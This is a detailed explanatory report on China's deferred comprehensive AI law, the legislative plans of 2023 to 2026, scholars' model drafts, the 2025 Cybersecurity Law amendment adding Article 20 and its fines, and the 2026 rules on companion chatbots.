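# China's comprehensive AI law after 2024: its deferral, the Cybersecurity Law amendment and the 2026 plans

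## What was the AI law, and how does a bill reach China's legislature?

China regulates artificial intelligence through separate sets of rules, each covering one technology or one kind of service. As of early November 2026, it has no comprehensive AI law, meaning a single national statute that covers AI across all sectors. In 2023 and 2024, the State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft Artificial Intelligence Law on its yearly list of bills. In 2025 it replaced the bill's name with a vaguer phrase. The legislature then added one article on AI to the existing Cybersecurity Law, and in 2026 officials again promised comprehensive legislation.

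The importance of the 2023 and 2024 listings depends on how a Chinese bill reaches a vote and how far the AI law got in that process.

### From ministry to vote

China's national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), meets in full session once a year. Its Standing Committee, a smaller permanent body, passes most Chinese laws between those sessions.

China Daily's *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026) lists the bodies that may submit a bill to the Standing Committee: the State Council, the Central Military Commission, the National Supervisory Commission (the anti-corruption agency), the supreme court, the top prosecution office, the legislature's special committees and the Council of Chairpersons (the Standing Committee's leadership). A group of Standing Committee members may also propose a bill jointly. Many bills come from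 the State Council, where a ministry or agency usually drafts them. The central bank, for example, was responsible for drafting the 2023 revision of the Anti-Money Laundering Law.

The Standing Committee by default reviews a submitted bill at three sessions, which typically takes six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature. Two reviews can be enough if the parties largely agree, and one if the bill is very narrow or amends only part of an existing law. Members may change a bill substantially but almost never reject or shelve it, so the hard part is getting it submitted. According to NPC Observer's *FAQs*, only one bill in the Standing Committee's history, an amendment to the Highway Law, failed to win a majority, and members have shelved four others indefinitely, most recently in 2017.

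A law passed through this process outranks anything a ministry can issue. The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which governs law-making, ranks the Constitution first, followed by laws, then administrative regulations, which the State Council issues on its own authority, and then the departmental rules of ministries and agencies. A lower text may not contradict a higher one. The state enforces this order through a procedure that NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) translates as "recording and review", in which issuing bodies file their texts and reviewers check them. A ministry may not use departmental rules to reduce people's rights or add to their duties unless a law, or a State Council regulation, decision or order, gives it a basis for doing so. An agency that wanted to make AI developers apply for a new kind of licence would therefore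 need such a basis first.

### What a place in a legislative plan is worth

The State Council and the Standing Committee each publish an annual legislative plan. The State Council's plan covers the bills it intends to send to the legislature and the administrative regulations it will issue itself. The Standing Committee's plan covers bills from every sponsor. The Standing Committee's staff body, the Legislative Affairs Commission, has had an office for drafting such plans since 2007, according to NPC Observer's *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature and Its "Invisible Legislators"* (2018).

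The State Council (2023) released its legislative plan for 2023 on 6 June. The annex, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (a list of the plan's projects and their drafters), sorts the bills into two tiers. The first contains 17 bills "to be submitted to the NPC Standing Committee for review" (拟提请全国人大常委会审议的法律案), each with a number and the name of the body drafting it. The second contains 34 bills that the State Council was "preparing to submit" (预备提请), listed without numbers or drafters. The AI law is twenty-fifth in the second tier, between a Radio and Television Law and a Pharmacists Law, and is listed only as 人工智能法草案, "draft Artificial Intelligence Law".

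An item of this kind is a preparatory project, which officials are to study and draft with no fixed date for review. Two days after the release, Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) mistakenly reported that the draft "will be submitted" to the Standing Committee that year. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) made the same mistake about the following year's plan, though it noted that the public could not see the draft.

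NPC Observer (2024) expects most preparatory projects in the Standing Committee's plans to become law eventually, but few to come up for review in the year of the plan. The later progress of other bills in the 2023 annex loosely fits this expectation. The amendments to the Accounting Law and the Statistics Law were in the same preparatory tier as the AI law, and the Standing Committee first reviewed both in April 2024. The Energy Law and the Atomic Energy Law were in the firm tier for 2023, but their first reviews also came in April 2024. The Social Assistance Law moved down from the State Council's firm tier in 2023 to the Standing Committee's preparatory projects in 2024. A listing shows that the leadership wants work done on a subject, but it does not commit anyone to a date, and a preparatory listing does not even commit anyone to submitting a bill.

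The Standing Committee never went as far as the State Council. Its five-year plan of September 2023, which NPC Observer (2023) translated in full, lists 130 projects, but an AI law is not one of them. The committee intends to take up 79 of the projects before its term ends in 2028 and the other 51 when conditions are ripe. The plan mentions AI only in a catch-all clause that allows for unlisted bills, including any needed to advance AI's "healthy development". Even the listed projects are guidelines, which the committee can adjust from year to year.

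The wording for 2024 was similar. The NPC Standing Committee's work plan for the year, *全国人大常委会２０２４年度立法工作计划* (2024), schedules 16 returning bills, most for a specific month, and 23 new ones, including an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law. It then lists preparatory projects, followed by subjects that still need research, including 人工智能健康发展等方面的立法项目, "legislative projects on matters such as the healthy development of artificial intelligence". The relevant bodies are to continue research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will schedule a review 视情, "as circumstances warrant". The legislature was therefore using the phrase "healthy development" before the State Council adopted it in 2025.

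The Standing Committee published that plan, which named AI as a topic but did not name a bill, on 8 May 2024. The State Council published its own plan a day later. Its official English summary, *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024), gives totals of 21 draft laws and 30 administrative regulations but does not mention AI. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that the draft AI law had "once again been included as a preparatory project" in the State Council's plan.

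The legislature's caution became clearer that July, when Wang Hongyu, head of the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, spoke about AI legislation at a conference in Beijing. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, Wang wanted to proceed in stages. Officials and courts should first interpret existing law more broadly to cover AI. Local governments or the State Council could be authorized to legislate for particular uses, such as connected vehicles. Urgent problems should be handled with "small, fast, and nimble" statutes or amendments to existing laws, and a general AI law should cover only issues common to the whole field. Wang also warned that China could lose its competitive position if it worried too much about safety. Geopolitechs concluded that no AI law would pass for at least two or three years, a forecast that has held so far.

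### The rules already in force

In the meantime, companies had to follow three sets of departmental rules, which by the end of 2024 covered most AI services open to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) issued all three together with other agencies. The provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require a service to tell users that an algorithm selects what they see and to let them switch off personal targeting. A service able to sway public opinion must also file its algorithm with the regulator. The provisions on deep synthesis (using AI to generate or alter text, images, audio or video), in force since January 2023, require providers to verify users' identities and to label synthetic content that could mislead the public. The interim measures on generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, require providers to use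 lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property, obtain consent to use personal information where the law requires it, and keep prohibited content out of their services' output. A generative service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm.

### Two drafts by scholars

While the official draft remained unpublished, academics published their own. These scholars' drafts are model laws without official status, and their influence varies. The introduction to *Forum* (Webster and Zhou), a collection of expert comments from Stanford's DigiChina project, describes what happened with personal data protection. A government office asked a team of scholars to work on the subject, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years, and little of that draft survives in the statute that took effect in 2021.

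Two such drafts of an AI law drew attention early. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published the first in August 2023 (English version in DigiChina's *Translation*, 2023). Seven drafters led by Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law released the second in March 2024 (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2024). Neither was an official bill. The note on the English translation of the Zhang draft describes it as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law". This overstates its status, because its Chinese title identifies it as a proposal from scholars.

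The drafters disagreed about who should regulate AI. The CASS group would create a National AI Office in charge of both developing and managing AI. Zhang's group would leave supervision with existing departments, each in its own field, under a national coordination mechanism. The case for a new office rests on an old complaint about "nine dragons governing water", meaning that several agencies claim the same subject. Mingli Shi, a commentator in the DigiChina forum, thought a new office alone would not solve this. Chinese privacy law had given the Cyberspace Administration a coordinating role, but supervision stayed fragmented. The new office would need its own powers of investigation and enforcement, and the older agencies would have to give up some of theirs.

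The CASS draft regulates risk through a "negative list" of AI products and services. Anyone who wants to develop or offer something on the list needs a permit first. The applicant must be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and must have staff and systems for safety, quality control and ethics review. The office would normally decide within 45 days of accepting the application. A provider of anything off the list only has to file information with the authorities within ten working days of launch. The draft gives only general criteria for what belongs on the list, so it could be light regulation or a heavy licensing regime depending on what the office put there. A second version, which Chinese legal institutes and universities published in April 2024, kept the division between listed and unlisted products and services.

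The draft from Zhang's group has no general permit system; developers and providers need a licence only where another law or administrative regulation requires one. Instead, it sets extra duties for "critical AI", which covers AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant effect on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) above a level of computing power, parameters and use that the draft does not specify. Providers of critical AI would have to register, and both developers and providers would have to name a responsible person, assess security risks at least once a year and keep an emergency plan. For serious violations, both drafts allow fines of up to 50 million yuan (about 7 million US dollars) or a share of the previous year's revenue, 4 per cent in the CASS text and 5 per cent in Zhang's.

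Under the CASS draft, a developer or provider that has neglected its duties under the law must pay compensation for harm caused by its AI unless it proves it was not at fault. Zhang's group applies this reversed burden of proof only to providers of critical AI. Other providers are liable if they failed in their duties, and users if they were at fault. Under another rule, similar to the one for internet platforms, a provider that learns of a user's infringement and fails to act in time shares liability for the further damage. A foundation model's provider shares liability for illegal uses built on the model if it knew or should have known of them and did nothing, unless the model is open-source.

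Qiheng Chen, another forum commentator, objected that the CASS text treated open-source models like any others, although their makers may be researchers without the resources for continuous compliance. Zhang's group excluded free and open-source AI entirely from the scope of its draft, along with scientific research and personal use.

The drafts differ most on training data. The CASS drafters want the state to open up more public data, and they require developers to manage the risks of collecting data and to guard against bias when processing and labeling it. They make no copyright exception for training. Zhang's group would let developers train on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differs from the material's original purpose, does not interfere with its normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner, and if the developer conspicuously marks the source. Four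 months later Wang Hongyu gave fair use in model training as an example of a problem to settle by interpreting China's existing laws.

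## How did the AI law leave the legislative plans, and how did it return?

The State Council listed a "draft Artificial Intelligence Law" in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, but not in its plans for 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it instead included one sentence about AI's "healthy development". In 2026 it strengthened that sentence into a promise of "comprehensive" legislation but still named no bill. The Standing Committee used almost the same words in both years.

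The wording comes mainly from the two bodies' annual plans and from the work report that Zhao Leji, the Standing Committee's chairman, delivers to the full legislature each March. The report previews the year's bills. *March 2025* (Changhao, 2025), an issue of NPC Observer's monthly newsletter, reproduced the preview for 2025, and the NPC Standing Committee's *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026) contains the one for 2026. The State Council annexed its 2025 plan to *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025). For 2026, China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates the project lists, and the newspaper Legal Daily quoted the passage on AI in Chinese in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). China Central Television (2026) reported remarks on the same legislation that Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, made at a press briefing.

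| Date | Text | Chinese wording | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2025 | Standing Committee work report, in Changhao | (official English version) | "intensify research on legislation in emerging sectors such as artificial intelligence" |
| 14 May 2025 | State Council plan | 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作 | Advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI |
| 14 May 2025 | NPC Standing Committee plan | 人工智能健康发展等方面的立法项目……视情安排审议 | Legislative projects on matters such as the healthy development of AI; schedule review as circumstances warrant |
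| 9 March 2026 | NPC Standing Committee work report | (official English version) | "strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence and other sectors" |
| 11 May 2026 | State Council plan, in Legal Daily | 加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法 | Accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI |
| 11 May 2026 | NPC Standing Committee plan | 人工智能健康发展等方面的立法项目……视情安排审议 | Same as in 2025 |
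| 27 May 2026 | Wu Zeng, in China Central Television | 加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法 | Speed up studying and advancing comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI |

### 2025: the bill loses its name

In March 2025 Zhao previewed 34 bills, none of them on AI. Zhao mentioned AI separately, as a field that needed more research, along with the digital economy, big data, autonomous driving, the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft) and aerospace. The regulatory news service MLex, in *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025), interpreted this as a "cautious stance" on comprehensive AI legislation, while industry was calling for growth and China was competing with the United States in technology.

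The State Council's plan followed on 14 May. Its annex lists 16 bills for submission to the Standing Committee and another 25 that the State Council was preparing to submit. The Radio and Television Law, which came just before the AI law on the 2023 list, is still among the 25, but the AI law is no longer listed. The plan's only reference to AI legislation is a sentence in the main text, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, after a list of regulations on copyright and historic towns. The sentence gives no bill title, drafting body or tier. It does not commit the State Council to a statute, because the word it uses, 立法 (legislation), also covers administrative regulations.

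Readers comparing the annexes could conclude that the State Council had dropped the law. Officials chose not to renew its preparatory listing, even though such a listing requires very little of them. The consultancy Trivium China put it more mildly the next day, writing in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder".

The Standing Committee's own plan, which *May 2025* (Changhao, 2025) also dates to 14 May, supports the milder reading. It schedules 37 projects for review, 14 of them returning and 23 new. Its preparatory projects include 22 named bills and three subjects without bill titles: the fiscal and tax system, unlawful conduct online, and the healthy development of AI. The relevant bodies were to press ahead with research and drafting on all of them. The legislature therefore kept AI among its preparatory projects in the same week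 that the State Council removed the bill's name.

The State Council gave up its commitment to a particular bill but kept the subject, so "did not advance" is too weak a description of its part. "Dropped" is too strong for the record as a whole. Even this reading needs some caution, because a title's absence from the published plan does not prove that drafting stopped. The plan carries a note that the text is abridged (本文有删减), and it tells ministries to keep studying projects that are not on the list.

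Such vague wording can come a year before a firm project. In the same plan, the State Council also promised to "advance legislation on outward investment" (推进对外投资立法), again without a title or a drafter. A year later the project was fourth on its list of regulations to issue or revise, with the Ministry of Justice, the NDRC (the state economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Commerce as drafters. But that project was an administrative regulation, not a bill, and the AI sentence did not lead to any listed project in 2026.

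The policy database Digital Policy Alert, in *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025), recorded a motion of 17 June 2025 for a law that would support innovation with state funding. This was probably a delegates' bill, which any delegation or any 30 delegates can submit at the legislature's annual session. Changhao counted 268 such bills in March 2025. They go to the legislature's special committees, which report at the end of the year on what should happen to them, and most do not lead directly to a vote. Changhao, in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, found no meaningful news about the AI law in the committees' year-end reports. The motion is evidence that some delegates still wanted the law, but not that anyone in government was moving it forward.

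### 2026: a stronger promise, still without a bill

Zhao's work report of 9 March 2026 again listed AI as a subject for research. This time AI was the only field Zhao named, and the rest were grouped as "other sectors". Zhao used firmer verbs for actual bills, saying the committee would "formulate" a finance law and "revise" the Road Traffic Safety Law. Zhao's account of the previous year covered the October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law but did not mention the article on AI that the amendment had added.

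Both plans for 2026 came out on 11 May. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), the state news agency's English notice, did not mention AI. But the State Council had changed its wording from 2025. It now wanted to "accelerate" the work, and it added the word "comprehensive" (综合性) to describe the legislation, which suggests a text covering AI in general.

The State Council also promised to speed up legislation on what it called the common elements of AI, namely data, computing power, algorithms, property rights (产权), network security and supply-chain security, and on important uses of the technology. China IP Law Update translates 产权 as "intellectual property rights", while MLex, in *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), has "data property rights". The Chinese term means only "property rights", so it is unclear from the plan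 whether the State Council meant copyright in training data, ownership of data, or both. The State Council intended to keep making narrower rules alongside the comprehensive law.

The promise appears only in the plan's introduction. The project lists contain 14 bills for submission, 28 that the State Council was preparing to submit, 24 administrative regulations to issue or revise, and many more regulations in preparation. None of them is an AI law or a general AI regulation, and no ministry has a published assignment to draft one. The State Council could have restored the title, as it did for the Pharmacists Law, which came just after the AI law on the 2023 list, was missing in 2025 and returned by name in 2026. The 28 bills also include a draft Aerospace Law, although Zhao's speech of March 2025 had mentioned aerospace, like AI, only as a field for research.

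The Standing Committee's plan contains no such promise. It again lists AI at the end of the preparatory projects, as a subject rather than a titled bill, in the same wording as the year before. By contrast, 11 of the 22 bills named as preparatory in 2025 moved up to the 2026 lists for review, including bills on state-owned assets, healthcare security and the Antarctic. Ten stayed where they were. The remaining bill, a revision of the National Defense Mobilization Law, is not in the 2026 plan, yet it came up for its second reading in August, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) of that month.

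The two plans can be reconciled, since the State Council can speed up its own drafting while the Standing Committee waits for something to schedule. Wu's remarks on 27 May fit this account. Wu, whose ministry coordinates the State Council's legislative work, spoke of "studying and advancing" (研究推进) comprehensive AI legislation, while the plan said only "advancing". The added "studying" may just be a habit of speech or the broadcaster's paraphrase. But in the same briefing Wu used the firmer "formulate" (制定) for a regulation on the unified national market, which already had a number and drafters in the plan.

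Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, did not take the new wording to mean that a law was imminent either. In July, Zhi confirmed to Legal Daily that AI was a preparatory project for the Standing Committee, and described a unified AI law as the last stage of a process that begins with rules for individual fields.

### No AI bill by November

The sessions in the second half of 2026 were the first real test of the promise to accelerate. On 25 August, the Standing Committee began reviewing a long list of bills. Xinhua mentioned no AI law among them, but the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law included a chapter on autonomous vehicles. Autonomous driving, another of the research fields from March 2025, had reached the legislature as part of an existing law.

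The August session also included an amendment to the Lawyers Law. The Standing Committee had listed this amendment only as preparatory for 2026, but the State Council had included it in its numbered list of 14 bills it intended to submit. For bills that the State Council drafts, its numbered list can therefore be a better guide to the coming months than the legislature's. The AI law was not on the State Council's numbered list in any plan from 2023 to 2026.

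The next session ran from 2 to 6 November. The NPC Standing Committee's leadership proposed an agenda with ten bills, on subjects from finance to criminal procedure. Its only AI item was the agreement on establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a treaty that is no substitute for a national AI statute. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) of 6 November reported that lawmakers ratified the treaty on the last day. They also adopted three new laws, a revised Water Law and a package of amendments to 15 existing laws.

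The committee can pass a law quickly. The law against cross-border corruption, one of the three new laws, was not in the committee's plan for 2025. It had its first reading in late August 2026 and passed on 6 November, about ten weeks later. The AI law is taking so long because neither the State Council nor any other body with the right to submit a draft has one ready, not because of the legislature's calendar.

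When the November session closed, the AI law had no published official draft, no named drafter and no date for a first review. The Standing Committee normally meets about every two months, so it could still take up a bill in late December. Even if it moved as fast as the cross-border corruption law, a bill first reviewed then would not pass before 2027.

### How long a deferral can last

The Personal Information Protection Law is the obvious precedent for a Chinese technology law stalling and later passing. The Standing Committee passed it in August 2021, sixteen years after the scholars' draft that Webster and Zhou described.

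In the meantime the legislature put rules on personal data into other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, so companies had duties long before there was a dedicated law, much as AI companies do now. The last stage was fairly quick by comparison. In 2018 the Standing Committee put the bill in the top tier of its five-year plan, among those it meant to take up before its term ended. It held the first review in October 2020 and passed the law at the third review, ten months later.

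Given this history, the removal of the AI law's title in 2025 is hard to read as a final decision, and the word "accelerate" is a weak basis for predicting a date. A firm place in a five-year plan was the change that mattered for the privacy law. The AI law still has no such place, although the committee can add it at any time.

The comparison is imperfect. The 2005 draft was a commissioned study, whereas the State Council itself announced the AI law, only months after ChatGPT appeared. AI has since appeared in every annual plan of both bodies, though often only in a phrase. With that much official attention, the AI law may well take less than sixteen years, but the privacy law's history gives no reason to expect it soon after it was first promised.

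## What did the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law add on AI?

The amendment added one article on AI, Article 20, which commits the state to supporting research and infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening supervision. The article imposes no duties on companies and sets no penalties. The rest of the amendment matters more to AI companies, because it raised the fines for neglecting network security and for failing to remove banned content.

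### How AI entered a bill about fines

The Cybersecurity Law, passed in 2016 and in force since June 2017, governs the building, running and use of networks in mainland China. Most of its duties fall on "network operators", meaning owners and managers of networks and providers of network services, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the amended text from a research centre at Georgetown University. Operators must guard their systems against intrusion, protect personal information and remove content that the law bans. Stricter duties apply to critical information infrastructure, which covers systems in fields such as energy, finance and transport whose failure could severely endanger national security or the public interest.

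Officials began revising the Cybersecurity Law to make it fit with two overlapping laws from 2021, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. AI had little to do with that decision. They consulted the public on a first set of changes in September 2022 and on a second in March 2025, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025). By then the revision had named drafters and a place in the top tier of the Standing Committee's five-year plan, both of which the AI law lacked.

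The Standing Committee first reviewed the bill on 8 September 2025. The bill aimed to align the law more closely with other laws and to grade penalties by type of violation, according to Xinhua's *China mulls amendment to cybersecurity law to strengthen legal responsibilities* (2025). Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) notes that this draft contained nothing on AI.

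An article on AI was added to the draft during the next six weeks. The Legislative Affairs Commission sent the draft to provincial legislatures, central departments and research institutions and posted it online for public comment. The public submitted 162 comments on the whole bill, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, which revises bills between readings, then recommended the AI article. Its report, translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), attributes the idea to some Standing Committee members, local authorities and members of the public, but gives no names or numbers. The second reading began on 24 October, and the Standing Committee adopted the amendment on 28 October. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

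Wang Xiang, the spokesperson of the Legislative Affairs Commission, explained the addition the day before the second reading. In China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025), Wang said AI had brought economic momentum but also new cybersecurity problems, and presented the addition as a way to balance development and security. The state broadcaster's report, 央视新闻's *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025), quotes Wang calling it a 原则性规定, a "provision of principle".

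Caixin interpreted the amendment as part of a strategic shift away from a single AI law, but the drafting history only weakly supports this. Officials had been preparing the bill for three years for other purposes, and lawmakers added the AI article late, on request. The addition does fit Wang Hongyu's 2024 advice to handle urgent problems by amending existing laws, although a statement of principle does not solve an urgent problem. The question of a single law also remained open, since the State Council promised "comprehensive" AI legislation seven months later.

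### Article 20, clause by clause

Article 20 is in the law's second chapter, on support and promotion, among provisions on technical standards, public education and training. The duties of network operators begin in the next chapter, with Article 23. The subject of every clause in Article 20 is "the state" (国家), and none names an agency, a company or a deadline.

Its opening clause supports basic research in AI theory and the development of "key technologies such as algorithms". This is a statement of policy, which doesn't entitle a laboratory to a grant or require any ministry to budget for one. Article 17 also imposes a loose duty, but it specifies who has it: the State Council and provincial governments must increase investment in cybersecurity technology.

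The infrastructure clause commits the state to advancing training data resources and computing power. It does not give developers access to any data set, and it leaves open whether they may train on copyrighted works. Zhang Linghan's group had drafted a detailed exception for such training.

Under the amendment's ethics clause, the state "improves AI ethical norms". This directs officials to keep writing norms, but the clause does not specify which officials or whether the norms should be binding. It also does not require companies to set up ethics committees or submit models for review.

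The clause on risk is no more detailed. The state is to strengthen the monitoring and assessment of risks, but the clause does not define the risks or specify who must assess them and how often. The drafters were more precise in Article 40, which requires operators of critical information infrastructure to test their networks at least once a year and submit the results to the responsible department.

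Article 20 comes closest to conferring a power when it commits the state to strengthening 安全监管, which can mean supervision of either safety or security. But it gives regulators no new powers. They can already order an operator to stop transmitting banned information under Article 52, and summon the head of a company whose network poses a relatively large security risk under Article 58.

Lawmakers adjusted the wording before the vote. The version in the committee's report would have had the state "innovate and enhance" AI safety supervision. The adopted text only requires the state to strengthen it, and adds the "application" of AI to the things the state promotes. The changes slightly favor industry, but the clauses are too general for them to have a practical effect that a company could measure.

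A second paragraph supports new methods of cybersecurity management and the use of AI to protect networks. Much of this was already in the 2016 law, which supported the use of "new network technologies" for the same purpose in a paragraph of the former Article 18 that the amendment deleted.

The political scientist Hung Chin-fu (2026), of National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, criticizes Article 20 for containing no right to privacy, no right to know and no means of challenging a decision. Hung is correct about the text. Elsewhere the law lets people demand the deletion of personal information that an operator has collected or used unlawfully, but it has no equivalent for decisions made by AI. Hung also considers the amendment an important step in the growth of digital authoritarianism in China. Article 20 gives less support to that claim, because it adds no power of surveillance or censorship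 to those already in the law. As Hung also writes, its placement in a security statute is highly symbolic.

### The new fines

Each penalty provision in the law lists the articles whose violation it punishes, and none lists Article 20. Two general provisions, on credit records and civil liability, cover any violation of the law, but Article 20 is addressed only to the state, so a company can hardly violate it.

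The higher fines apply to older duties. The table gives the two sets of fines most relevant to an AI service, in yuan, from CSET's translation. One million yuan is about 140,000 US dollars.

| Failure | Fine for the company | Fine for the people responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of basic security duties (Article 61) | Up to 50,000, at the regulator's discretion | None |
| The same, if the company refuses to correct it or it causes harm | 50,000 to 500,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
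| The same, with severe consequences such as a large data leak | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| The same, with exceptionally severe consequences | 2 million to 10 million | 200,000 to 1 million |
| Failure to stop, delete or report banned content (Article 69) | Up to 500,000, at the regulator's discretion | None |
| The same, if the company refuses to correct it or the case is serious | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 |
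| The same, with exceptionally severe impact or consequences | 2 million to 10 million | 200,000 to 1 million |

Before the amendment, an ordinary network operator that neglected its security duties risked a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, and an operator of critical infrastructure 1 million, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). In its summary, the new 10 million yuan maximum for security failures applies to critical infrastructure, and the limit for everyone else is 2 million. The amendment itself is less clear. Its example of an exceptionally severe consequence is critical infrastructure losing its main functions, but the sentence covers failures by both kinds of operator, and the words "such as" before the example suggest that other consequences could count. An AI company outside critical infrastructure therefore probably faces a limit of 2 million yuan for a data leak,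 but it can't rule out a higher fine.

Article 69, on banned content, clearly applies to network operators in general. In the worst cases, regulators must also order a measure such as suspending the business, closing the website or app, or revoking a licence.

The amendment also widened the law's reach abroad, from foreign attacks on critical infrastructure to any foreign activity that endangers China's cybersecurity. If the consequences are severe, the authorities may freeze assets. This provision is separate from Article 20 and could in principle apply to a foreign AI developer, but only for endangering networks.

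### One chatbot, three layers of rules

Suppose a company offers the Chinese public a companion chatbot designed for continuing emotional conversation. An intruder copies the chat records of a million users through a flaw the company knew about but had not fixed.

Article 20 imposes no obligations on the company here, but the rest of the Cybersecurity Law does. The company should have appointed someone responsible for security, encrypted important data and kept network logs for at least six months (Article 23). It should have repaired the flaw as soon as it found it, and told users and the authorities (Article 24). It also needed an emergency plan and had to report the incident (Article 27). If regulators find that it neglected these duties and that the leak was large, the fine is between 500,000 and 2 million yuan. The law does not define "large". The fine is for the neglect that led to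 the leak, so a company that had met all its duties would not owe it just because an intruder got in. For misuse of personal information, the law refers regulators to other statutes, chiefly the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's revenue.

Five agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration issued interim measures on human-like interactive services on 10 April 2026, and these departmental rules took effect on 15 July. Providers must protect conversation data with measures such as encryption and access controls. They may not use sensitive personal information from the conversations to train models without the user's separate consent, unless a law or administrative regulation allows it. They must carry out a safety assessment when they launch the service, and again when it reaches one million registered users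 or 100,000 monthly active users. The measures do not cover customer-service bots or work assistants that offer no continuing emotional interaction, but the 2023 measures on generative AI still apply to those that serve the public.

The law is less clear if the same chatbot writes a text that incites separatism. Article 13 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids anyone to use networks for that purpose, but leaves the punishment to other laws. Article 49, which the large new fines enforce, requires network operators to find and remove banned content in "information published by their users". Text that a model writes in a private chat does not obviously fit that description. If a user posted the text on a social network, it would fit, and the duty to remove it would fall on the social network. The chatbot company could still face the fines if regulators found the text and ordered the company to stop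 transmitting it and delete it, and the company did not comply.

Departmental rules close this gap by regulating the output. The 2023 measures already required providers to keep banned content out of it. The 2026 measures repeat that ban for companion services and add bans on emotional manipulation, flattery that makes users dependent and content that encourages suicide. Providers of these services must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and step in when someone shows signs of self-harm. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

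The fines under these measures are much lower. If a law or administrative regulation already sets a penalty for the violation, regulators must apply that penalty. Otherwise, they can warn the company. If it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, they order the service to stop and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation has harmed someone's life or health. These lower fines will probably apply to a companion chatbot that fosters dependence, because the Cybersecurity Law has no penalty for that.

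A case reported in People's Daily (2026) shows that the general duties can apply to AI products without an AI-specific rule. A Beijing company's app collected data on which other apps its users had installed, even when the app was not in use, and demanded unnecessary storage access when users uploaded AI avatars. The regulator warned and fined the company under the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law for collecting more data than it needed.

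### Does Article 20 support later AI rules?

The best argument that the article matters legally is that it helps regulators rather than binding companies. Caixin reported that the lawyer Zhang Yanlai considers it a legal foundation for future AI safety rules. This is plausible because ministries need a basis in higher-level law to impose new duties, and a statute that mentions AI by name might provide one.

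The agencies published the draft measures on human-like services in December 2025, two months after the legislature adopted Article 20, and the final text after Article 20 took effect. The first article of the final text cites the Cybersecurity Law as a whole but does not mention Article 20. It also cites the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the regulations on protecting minors online. The draft had a longer list, which also included the Civil Code and the Science and Technology Progress Law. The lawyers Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei (2026) explained the list by the absence of a dedicated AI statute, which left the regulator to borrow from other basic laws.

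The deep synthesis provisions of 2022 and the generative AI measures of 2023 both cite the Cybersecurity Law in their first articles, although the law did not mention AI until the 2025 amendment. Fang Yu (2026), a legal adviser writing in Legal Daily, describes it as the main higher-level basis for China's rules on online content, a role that comes from its older provisions. The 2026 measures therefore follow an existing practice in citing the law. The citation is not evidence that Article 20 made them possible, though the article may still have been relevant, since an agency can rely on an article without citing it by number.

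The measures cap fines at 100,000 and 200,000 yuan, the same ceilings that the State Council set in 2021 for fines that ministries create themselves when no law or administrative regulation provides one. Although a statute with an AI article was in force, the agencies still had to stay within those ceilings.

Other AI rules followed in the same weeks. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a law-firm review by 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lists trial measures on AI ethics review, which ten departments issued on 2 April, and a draft on digital humans (computer-generated characters). The ethics measures correspond closely to one clause of Article 20. The draft of the ethics measures, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required companies and universities that create AI systems to set up an ethics review committee or use an outside one. Reviewers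 are to consider human well-being, fairness and whether a system is controllable and trustworthy, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

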